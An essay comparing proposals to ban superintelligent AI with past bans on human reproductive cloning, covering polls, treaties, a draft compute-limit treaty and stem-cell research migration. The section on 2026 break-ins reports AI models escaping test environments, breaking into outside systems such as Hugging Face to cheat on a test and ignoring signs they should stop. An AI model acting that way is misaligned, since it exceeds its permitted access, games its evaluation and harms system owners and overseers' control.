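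Researchers also disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off and that language models will not lead to it, as Tarassenko explained to the Lords. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if every other company and country did too. Scientists who condemned reproductive cloning set no such condition, because none of them would have lost a race by abstaining.

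Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argues that the demand for consensus is a problem because scientists would have to build a superintelligent system, or at least large parts of one, to find out whether it was safe. A strict ban would then block the research needed to lift it, and exempting an approved group would give that group a monopoly. Biologists faced less of a dilemma because they could study cloning in sheep and monkeys while the ban on cloning people stayed in force.

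"Human control" might come to play the role for AI that human dignity played for cloning. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in a RUSI commentary that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

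The phrase "human control" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept, but it commits a government to less than UNESCO's description of cloning as contrary to human dignity, which condemned the act itself. A government can favour human control and still build frontier AI, saying that its own systems are under control.

### What the public wants

Support for an AI ban depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published alongside the institute's statement, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, who first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". In Britain, ControlAI worked with YouGov to survey 2,344 adults, and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports some of the results.

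Both organisations campaign for a ban. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has no such stake, and neither does the news organisation Politico, which surveyed Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az summarised Politico's results in Russian in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports voter support for the Sanders and Casar bill.

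| Place and date | Position | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models | 60% | Slashdot |
| United States, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | Transformer |
| United States, 2025 | Never develop it, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| United States, September 2026 | Back the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% | Common Dreams |
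| United States, September 2026 | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| United States, September 2026 | Slow development down | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Six countries, September 2026 | AI has gone far enough and should slow down | 45–51% | Vesti.az |
| Six countries, September 2026 | Build more powerful models for the sake of their benefits | 31–40% | Vesti.az |

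In one poll, 68 per cent of American voters backed a bill that would immediately pause much frontier development. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, only 30 per cent of American adults chose to stop development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and many people who might have said yes to a ban preferred a slowdown. The cloning polls show a similar gap between the nearly nine in ten people who thought cloning was wrong and the 58 per cent who wanted an outright ban.

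Other surveys also suggest that most people want AI companies to proceed carefully. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that respondents wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. A nine-country survey described by Social Europe found demand for "rules, not bans".

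Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently got this figure by subtracting the 5 per cent in the institute's poll who favoured fast, unregulated development, but the remainder includes the 73 per cent who wanted slow, heavily regulated development. A fairer summary is that about a third of Americans would stop development, and more would accept a halt if they weren't offered a milder choice.

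Outside the rich English-speaking countries, people are less worried. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI. In 25, most of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Social Europe reports that half of Americans think AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent of continental Europeans. In Poland, Hungary, Italy, France and Germany, more than 40 per cent of people had no firm view of AI's merits.

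An American ban on frontier AI development would not find the ready agreement abroad that a cloning ban would have found. Public opinion of AI is improving in some countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 9 in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Familiarity is one likely reason. More than a billion people use AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that in March 2026, 51 per cent of Americans had used it to research something they were curious about, and 27 per cent said they had never used it, down from 33 per cent a year earlier. In 1997, by contrast, hardly anyone wanted a human clone, and nobody had experience of benefiting from one.

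### The break-ins of 2026

AI has had no single event like Dolly, but several incidents in the summer of 2026 came close. In July, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts a large online library of AI models. Anthropic then disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

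Campaigners treated these as warnings. Sanders and Casar announced their bill about six weeks after the OpenAI story. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Kaplan drew the opposite conclusion from the Hugging Face case, arguing that the program did what its operators asked and had no goals of its own. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such attacks and told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The model inferred that Hugging Face's files might help it cheat on the test, so it broke in. Once free, it finished its task and reported the results.

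Anthropic's cases count against that reassuring reading. Its models believed, or had been told, that they were in a simulation, but the company concluded that they had discounted evidence that they were not and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. A system that ignores signs that it should stop can do damage without having goals of its own. Even so, the facts are open to argument in a way that the existence of a living cloned sheep was not.

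The incidents also had less effect on public opinion than Dolly did. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. The more common worry is a reason for laws on misuse, which a government can pass without stopping development. A British politician who wants regulation told Fortune (2026) that finding any mention of the OpenAI attack meant scrolling a long way through the news.

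A worse incident might have more effect. The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* compares a future AI disaster to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, but the author credits it with regulations that made new reactors uneconomic. The author argues that the public could blame an industry for a meltdown, whereas most people did not think anyone had made Covid. By the same argument, everyone would know which company to blame if an AI system killed many people.

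Several readers disagreed. One thought that a large disaster would bring strong rules and international agreements, but that the more likely small ones would not. Another pointed out that the rules on nuclear power did not restrict military programmes. The nuclear comparison also gives little support to the hope that alarm will spread a ban abroad. Governments responded to the Three Mile Island accident according to how much they needed nuclear power. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders some years before it, partly because of cost, and France went on building dozens of reactors after it.

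### Whether a taboo would form

Some supporters of a ban think it would need little policing once people understood the danger. They point out that there are no human clones, even though no police state prevents cloning. Tegmark made a version of this argument in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He said someone could have made a lot of money from cloning and improving people, but scientists and the public found the idea disgusting, stigmatised it and eventually banned it.

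His account overstates the temptation, because there was little demand for clones and, as far as anyone knows, no large company ever tried to produce one. The taboo held back a few eccentric doctors, but it has not been tested against an industry. Sceptics make this their main reply, since several rich companies are already trying to build superintelligence and investors expect enormous returns.

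Those who doubt that an AI ban would spread also point to how soon developers can benefit. A clone would take nine months to gestate and decades to grow up, while a company can sell access to a new model within weeks. They add that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, so one defector could undo everyone else's restraint. The chips that train frontier AI also have harmless uses. And few people feel disgust at software that helps them with everyday tasks such as writing emails.

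Supporters of a ban can answer some of these objections. A government need not stigmatise every graphics card, because at present only very large clusters of chips can train a frontier model. Disgust may come later, when machines take over jobs that people value. Powerful interests don't always protect a practice from becoming taboo. Eminent scientists and many governments supported eugenics before Nazi crimes discredited it.

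Eugenics is the strongest of these examples because it was already established and respectable. But it took an atrocity to turn opinion against it, and even then the change was slow. Sweden did not repeal its compulsory sterilisation law until the 1970s.

The objection about money seems decisive for frontier AI as companies now sell it, and less so for superintelligence. A norm could still form against a system that nobody yet owns or depends on, particularly in countries with no prospect of building one. However, a company may reach superintelligence gradually, by releasing better versions of a product that customers already like, whereas nobody could have cloned a baby in such gradual steps.

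## Treaties and international organisations

A treaty could bring in governments that would never copy another country's ban on frontier AI development. When bans spread by imitation, one country has to go first and may wait years for others to follow. Under a treaty, governments make the same commitment to one another, and the terms can delay that commitment until enough of them have ratified it. This matters more for frontier AI than it did for reproductive cloning, because governments lost almost nothing by banning cloning early, while a government that banned frontier AI alone would worry about rivals that had not.

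### The Oviedo Convention and its protocol

The main treaties against reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing come from the Council of Europe. (The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bans reproductive cloning, but Langlois points out that it applies only to EU law.) The Council's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997, about six weeks after the news of Dolly. Governments had settled the text the previous November, so it does not mention cloning. Article 13 permits changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change descendants' genomes.

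The Council of Europe then drafted a protocol that prohibits any intervention meant to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after Dolly was announced. The drafters could work this fast partly because they left each country to define "human being", and so to settle the hardest question, whether a cloned embryo in a laboratory counts as one. Slovakia and Greece could therefore draw on the same protocol and reach opposite conclusions about research cloning.

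Each treaty needed only five ratifications to take effect. The convention came into force in December 1999 and the protocol in March 2001. The 2020 survey of genome-editing rules listed 29 countries under the convention. Six more (Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine) had signed but not ratified it. The protocol had 23 ratifications in 2016, when the Council had 47 members.

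Germany and Britain never signed the convention, for opposite reasons. German critics thought it gave too little protection to embryos and to patients who cannot consent. Britain licenses scientists to create embryos for research, which the convention forbids. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped draft the convention and could have joined, but none did. China is also outside it. The convention therefore does not bind most of the countries with the strongest biotechnology industries, although several of them have their own bans.

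Countries may have changed their laws in order to join, or joined because their laws already complied. The dates help to tell which. Nine of the 30 countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's cloning survey have ratified the convention:

| Country | Law covering reproductive cloning | Ratified the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1988 | 1999 |
| Iceland | 1996 | 2004 |
| Denmark | 1997 | 1999 |
| Switzerland | 1998 | 2008 |
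| Finland | 1999 | 2009 |
| Greece | 2002 | 1998 |
| Norway | 2003 | 2006 |
| France | 2004 | 2011 |
| Portugal | 2006 | 2001 |

Seven of the nine countries legislated before ratifying the convention. Spain and Iceland did so before it opened for signature. The other five could have legislated in order to ratify, but Finland and Switzerland then took ten years to do so and France took seven, so ratification was probably not the main purpose. Greece and Portugal ratified first and legislated later.

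The convention probably changed more in eastern Europe, where the genome-editing survey found several countries with no other ban on heritable changes. Many of these governments were trying to join the European Union at the time, and ratifying a human rights treaty was an easy way to show that they belonged. They may have had no strong view about genomes, but a single treaty still extended a ban to countries that might otherwise have had none. This is better evidence of diffusion than anything in the national cloning laws.

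Ratifying a treaty did not always give prosecutors a law to use. UNESCO's 2008 study notes that some states apply the treaties without having passed their own legislation. The convention requires its parties to provide appropriate sanctions but does not set a sentence, and a court would have difficulty imprisoning someone without one.

A treaty can also make a ban harder to abandon. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention bans interventions intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. The Council's bioethics committee re-examined the article in 2021 in light of CRISPR and left it unchanged. Britain, which is not a party to the convention, legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015. The treatment gives a child mitochondrial DNA from a donor, which daughters can pass on to their own children. A party to the convention would first have had to argue that Article 13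 does not cover the treatment.

### Four years at the United Nations

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a convention against reproductive cloning alone. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted the convention to ban research cloning too. Belgium proposed a compromise in 2003, under which every party would ban reproductive cloning and choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

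The assembly's legal committee never chose between the drafts. In November 2003 it voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone debate for two years. The full assembly shortened the delay to one year, but neither side changed its position in that time, so delegates gave up on a convention and settled for a declaration.

The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. Another 36 did not vote, so fewer than half of the 191 members supported the declaration, even though it was not binding. France and Germany had started the process together, but France voted against the declaration and Germany voted for it. Britain and China, which both allowed research cloning, also voted against it.

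Langlois notes that the declaration's wording is ambiguous. It asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Opponents of research cloning can read that as a total ban, while supporters can argue that research cloning is compatible with human dignity and so isn't covered. Britain announced that it would continue to permit research cloning.

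UNESCO's working group concluded that most of the dispute was about linking reproductive cloning to other kinds, so the 71 governments that voted against or abstained did not necessarily oppose or doubt a ban on cloning babies. According to Langlois, some states feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning. They preferred no treaty to a narrow one, while states that wanted to pursue the research preferred no treaty to one that banned both kinds. The same disagreement had already stalled cloning legislation in the US Congress.

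Neither side had much reason to compromise, because both could tolerate having no treaty. No laboratory was close to producing a cloned baby, and any government that wanted a ban could pass one at home.

### UNESCO tries again

In 2008 UNESCO set up a working group to consider whether anything had changed. The group thought the UN had made a mistake by arguing about the moral status of embryos. It recommended a binding convention that would handle reproductive cloning separately from all other embryo research and define it by the transfer of an embryo to a womb.

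According to Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, many delegates in October 2008 expected a repeat of the fight at the General Assembly. The next year the group retreated, calling a convention premature and recommending more dialogue, but in 2010 it again proposed a convention or a moratorium. The American delegation was perplexed to see the idea return. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one of UNESCO's independent experts asked why they thought a convention premature in 2010 when they had thought one timely in 2001.

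By 2011 the experts disagreed too. Some were no longer convinced by one of the main arguments against reproductive cloning, that other people would expect a clone to turn out like the original. Their committee worked by consensus, which in effect gave each member a veto. It declined to adopt the group's statement, and UNESCO dropped the subject that year.

UNESCO's experts returned to cloning in 2014 as part of a wider review of genetics and human rights. This time the committee of government representatives, which had been the main obstacle, called their recommendation of a ban "pertinent and timely". Their final report in 2015 put a binding treaty against reproductive cloning first on its list of proposals for governments. But the experts' programme for the next two years did not mention cloning, and UNESCO never began drafting a treaty.

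Langlois attributes much of this to the way UNESCO worked. At the 2011 meeting, the experts publicly discussed cloning for little more than an hour. The improvement in 2015, after UNESCO had allowed more time for debate, gives this explanation some support. But by then the United States had also left the committee of governments, and in 2013 scientists had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos for the first time, which may have made the danger seem less remote. Langlois would rather see governments, scientists and companies share their experience in workshops and make their own pledges, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement.

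In 2011, UNESCO's working group proposed banning reproductive cloning and leaving research cloning to each country. Governments still refused, which complicates the lesson usually drawn from the UN, that the two issues should be kept separate. By then they associated any cloning treaty with a bitter argument, and most of those that cared had their own laws. A ban on reproductive cloning alone probably had its best chance in 2001, before anyone had tied it to research cloning. The Council of Europe had used a similar chance in 1997, when it wrote its protocol without settling what an embryo is.

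### How a ban on superintelligence could become tied to other limits

Almost any government could say it opposes an AI system nobody can control, just as almost every government opposed cloning babies. A treaty conference would have more trouble deciding what else to prohibit. Some campaigners also want to stop data centre construction, as Senator Sanders does in a separate bill, or to pause the training of models much like those already on sale. A government that accepted a ban on superintelligence might reject a treaty that included these measures. Campaigners who think today's models are already too dangerous might reject a ban on superintelligence alone, fearing it would legitimise everything short of it.

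Poorer countries could demand wider access to AI, which would conflict with restrictions on it. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, so that every country would have some computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's final document asked governments and companies to invest more in AI in the global South. Negotiators of a treaty restricting large collections of chips would have to reassure these countries that it wasn't designed to keep them poor.

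Negotiators would find it harder to separate a narrow AI ban from a wide one than diplomats did with cloning. A state can forbid doctors to transfer cloned embryos to a womb while still letting scientists make them in the laboratory. American opponents of research cloning disputed this, arguing that once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a transfer. AI development has no such final step to forbid, so a useful treaty would also have to restrict some weaker systems, even if its supporters don't object to those systems themselves.

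Compromise would be easier in one respect than it was for cloning. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life cannot accept a middle position, but governments that disagree about a limit on computing power can. If one wants 10^24 operations and another 10^26, they can agree on 10^25.

### What one draft treaty would prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how broad a ban can become once someone works out how to enforce it. The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill and about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 operations before starting them. People could keep using existing models.

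The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, developers could keep improving their algorithms until a permitted training run produced a dangerous system. The research ban is probably the most contentious part of the draft, because it would make some ordinary computer science illegal, and governments would have to decide which papers and experiments the ban covered.

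Verification would focus mainly on chips. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022, and keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need less than three days. Anyone who wanted to cheat and get results soon would therefore have to hide thousands of chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Inspectors would trace chips from the factories that make them, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find undeclared sites.

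The researchers want the United States and China to lead the coalition, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. A treaty could protect each country from having to act alone by taking effect only once both had ratified it, but either could then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several have not done so. The Oviedo Convention avoided this problem by requiring only five ratifications, but an AI treaty ratified by five countries without frontier developers would make little difference.

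### Objections to an AI treaty

In the Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that governments could not check compliance with such treaties. Nuclear weapons require scarce, bulky components, and everyone knows what inspectors are trying to prevent. To monitor AI, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which governments and companies would refuse to give. Training is also becoming cheaper, so inspectors would have more places to watch.

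Their point about access is strongest against the treaties they mainly have in mind, which would require AI to be safe or fair. An inspector enforcing a computing limit needs to know only how many chips a facility has and what kind of work they are doing, and does not need a full copy of the model. But a data centre serving customers can look much like one training a new model, so the inspector would need some access to the work itself. Enforcing the research ban in the 2025 draft would require far more intrusion, because a scientist can test many ideas on a small computer.

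Falling costs are a more serious problem because the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would outlaw more work and would probably reopen the argument about how much the ban should cover.

McBride and Thierer also expect authoritarian states to cheat. They think the United States would restrict itself while its rivals used the time to catch up or overtake it, and they note that China declined to sign even a non-binding document on the military use of AI. This objection depends on the first one, because it assumes that cheating would go undetected long enough to matter. An American government would be right to refuse a treaty if inspectors could not reliably find large clusters, but if they could, it would learn of a violation in time to resume its own work.

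The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a shorter dismissal by its president, Froman. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he calls Miotti's proposed treaty "rather draconian" and jokes that Anthropic's model Fable 5 might write a solid first draft, but he gives no argument against the treaty. The rest of the essay arguably supports Miotti's case, because it describes the US government blocking foreigners' access to a commercial model on security grounds and concludes that governments, not companies, will now decide which models are too dangerous.

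### Why the cloning bans needed no inspectors

The Oviedo Convention has no inspectors, so nobody checks fertility clinics for cloned embryos on the Council of Europe's behalf. The Council's secretary general may ask a party to explain how its law implements the convention, and the European Court of Human Rights may advise on what the text means.

The bans on reproductive cloning worked because no government wanted to cheat. A country that secretly produced a cloned baby would gain no money or military strength from it, so other countries had no reason to fear being left behind. The people who wanted to clone or edit babies usually also wanted fame. The Raelians held a press conference about a clone that probably never existed, and He Jiankui announced his own experiment, which led to his prosecution in China.

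A ban can also survive an occasional violation that is discovered late, if the harm is limited. After the gene-edited twins were born, the Chinese authorities could still punish the scientist and tighten the law, and the harm was confined to a few children and their possible descendants.

A company or an army could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking a ban on frontier AI, and would have good reason to hide the violation. If supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, a single violation could also cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent, and punishing the violator afterwards would not help. Governments would need to detect a violation while it was still being prepared.

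The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of relying on promises. It banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades afterwards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar point about AI in September 2026, warning that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

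Some countries could still join an AI ban without much inspection. If a country has no large data centres, its neighbours can be fairly sure that it is not training a frontier model. But they would need to monitor it if someone started to build a large data centre there.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss verification as part of managing frontier AI rather than banning it. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signers came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya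 and South Africa, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

An institution like this could one day administer a ban, since it would have agreed thresholds and a way of checking them. The appeal does not propose what states should do once they convene, which is what they would be most likely to disagree about.

President Macron of France gathered a partly different group on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signers vary because the declaration stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added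 Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for an AI ban, therefore joined neither declaration, though they have been discussing AI with each other separately.

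The signers of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". That qualifier gives companies much discretion, but the promise of outside evaluation partly answers McBride and Thierer, who wrote that companies had refused to give AI safety institutes early access. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian text omits the word.

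CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and describes advanced AI as a driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress". UNESCO's 1997 declaration, by contrast, condemned reproductive cloning. The Paris Call is closer to what Langlois recommended for cloning, which was to involve companies and researchers and use voluntary commitments instead of a treaty. Such an arrangement may well improve safety testing, but it gives a government little reason to halt its own AI development because it doesn't oblige any rival to do the same.

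On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres called on UN members to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

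In the same speech, Guterres again called for a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not ask for one on frontier AI. A year is short by UN standards, since the General Assembly took almost four to produce a non-binding declaration on cloning. Many governments are also new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework.

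## Economic competition and research that moves abroad

Hardly anyone lost income when governments banned reproductive cloning. Human embryonic stem cells were a harder case because universities, companies and patients all hoped to gain from them. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and they were the main reason scientists wanted to clone embryos for research. Obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo a few days old. Legislators who objected to the research had to weigh their objection against jobs and possible cures, and they could see that other places were competing for both.

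### Restrictions in the American states

In *What Drives States to Restrict Stem Cell Research?*, Hearn, Lacy and Levine used a hazard model to study American states from 1998, when Michigan adopted the first restriction in their data, to 2007. By then, eight states had restricted stem cell research by outlawing particular practices or limiting the use of state money, and ten had adopted policies to support it.

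A state was more likely to adopt a restriction if it had a Republican governor, conservative citizens, low unemployment and more neighbours that had already passed stem cell laws. There is no such statistical evidence of neighbours' influence for the cloning bans. But Hearn and colleagues counted neighbours' laws of any type, so the effect could include states that restricted the research in response to a neighbour that supported it. Conservative and liberal states also responded differently to the laws around them. Nearby laws may have put the subject on the agenda, while each state's own politics decided the outcome. A national AI ban could likewise prompt one foreign government to copy it and another to subsidise its own developers.

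The finding on unemployment fits an economic explanation, since a state with plenty of jobs has less to lose by turning an industry away. But the model has many explanatory factors and only eight adoptions, so one or two unusual states could change the result. Neighbouring states also tend to be alike, so North and South Dakota, which both banned the research in 2003, might have done so without influencing each other.

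The same three researchers later studied supportive as well as restrictive policies in *The origins of human embryonic stem cell research policies* (2013). They again found that policies in neighbouring states mattered, along with party politics, a state's existing laws on moral questions and the strength of its scientific community. Some of the apparent influence between states may have come from the federal government. Karch (2012), in *Vertical Diffusion and the Policy-Making Process*, examined the bills that state legislators introduced between 1999 and 2008 and pointed to a televised address by President Bush as one influence on them. The address reached every state at once, much as the news about Dolly reached every country.

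### California's $3 billion

On 9 August 2001, Bush limited federal funding to research on stem cells that laboratories had already extracted, though scientists could still use private or state money. In November 2004, 59 per cent of Californian voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years. A study commissioned by its supporters predicted direct economic benefits of between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion.

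Other states feared that their scientists would leave. Daniel Perry, who led a coalition of patient groups and universities, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that people had previously argued about when life begins, but that now "the debate is all about economic development." Connecticut promised $100 million in 2005, and New York set aside $600 million in 2007. The governor of Illinois wrote to leading scientists in Missouri, where legislators were trying to ban the research, and urged them to move to his state.

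A 2007 list from the Pew Charitable Trusts has seven states that funded the research and six that banned it. All six bans dated from 2003 or earlier, before California passed Proposition 71, while the funding programmes dated in the list began in 2004 or later. Iowa repealed a 2002 ban in 2007. Missouri's voters put a right to do the research into the state constitution, and in 2008 Michigan's voters legalised research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. California's vote was not the only cause, because New Jersey had set aside money ten months earlier and many states disliked Bush's policy anyway. But after large sums became available, laws permitting the research spread faster than bans.

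Scientists did pay attention to these laws. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports a late 2005 survey of American stem cell scientists that drew 365 usable replies. Among heads of laboratories, 34 per cent said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent in less contentious fields. Stem cell scientists in restrictive states rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine controlled for age, tenure and other differences. A proposed $380 million programme in New Jersey raised out-of-state scientists' average interest in working there from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten.

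These were intentions, and many people who consider moving stay put. Laboratory heads also cared more about collaborators than about state funding, which was the most important consideration for only 15 per cent of them. But California did recruit heavily. According to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*, a third of the job offers stem cell researchers received within the United States were for positions there. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* reports that in 2012–2013, 42 per cent of American papers related to human embryonic stem cells had an author in California, compared with 18 per cent of cancer papers. California was already strong in the field before it offered the money, so the programme explains only part of that gap. Maryland and New York also funded the research but gained no comparable lead.

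### What restrictions did to the research

Bush's policy seems to have moved research more than it reduced it. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with papers in two fields that the policy did not affect. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of the embryonic stem cell papers, about the same as their share of the other two fields. Within the country, the work became concentrated in states that paid for it. American scientists also collaborated more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules. Furman, Murray and Stern found greater harm to American research, which lessened in later years.

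Countries with stricter rules produced a smaller share of papers on human embryonic stem cells than of other stem cell papers. Ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced only 11 per cent of the embryonic papers but 28 per cent of the others. Singapore and Israel, which had permissive rules, each produced 4 per cent of the embryonic papers and 1 per cent of the others.

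In *Ethics vs. Innovation?*, Fink (2007) compared rich countries and found less innovation in stem cell research where embryo laws were strict, but he attributed most of the difference to long-standing features of each country's innovation system. Permissive laws also did not automatically produce a successful biotechnology industry. His explanation fits Germany less well, which was strong in stem cell research generally but had half its usual share of the research that its law restricted.

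The German scientist Oliver Brüstle told Russo that he thought about moving abroad every day. German law forbade him to extract new embryonic stem cells but let him work with imported ones if a foreign laboratory had extracted them before 2002. Germany also contributed to European research funds that paid for work abroad that was illegal in Germany. Similarly, companies and public services in a country that banned frontier AI development could end up buying access to models that are illegal to build there.

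One country's restraint can also encourage others to do more. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with people in China, India and Brazil who described regenerative medicine as a strategic field to enter because the United States and some other countries were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. In the hazard model, this would appear as a negative ρ, meaning that a restriction in one country makes restrictions elsewhere less likely.

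### Mitochondrial replacement

Patients, like scientists, can go abroad to do what their own country forbids. This is called regulatory arbitrage, and the best-documented recent example in reproductive medicine is mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can make a child gravely ill. To avoid this, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor egg or embryo from which they have removed the nucleus. The child then has the parents' nuclear DNA and the donor's mitochondria.

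Britain's 2015 law allows mitochondrial replacement only to prevent mitochondrial disease. In the United States, the spending clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos also blocks it. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* reports that most observers expected the first birth from the treatment to be in Britain.

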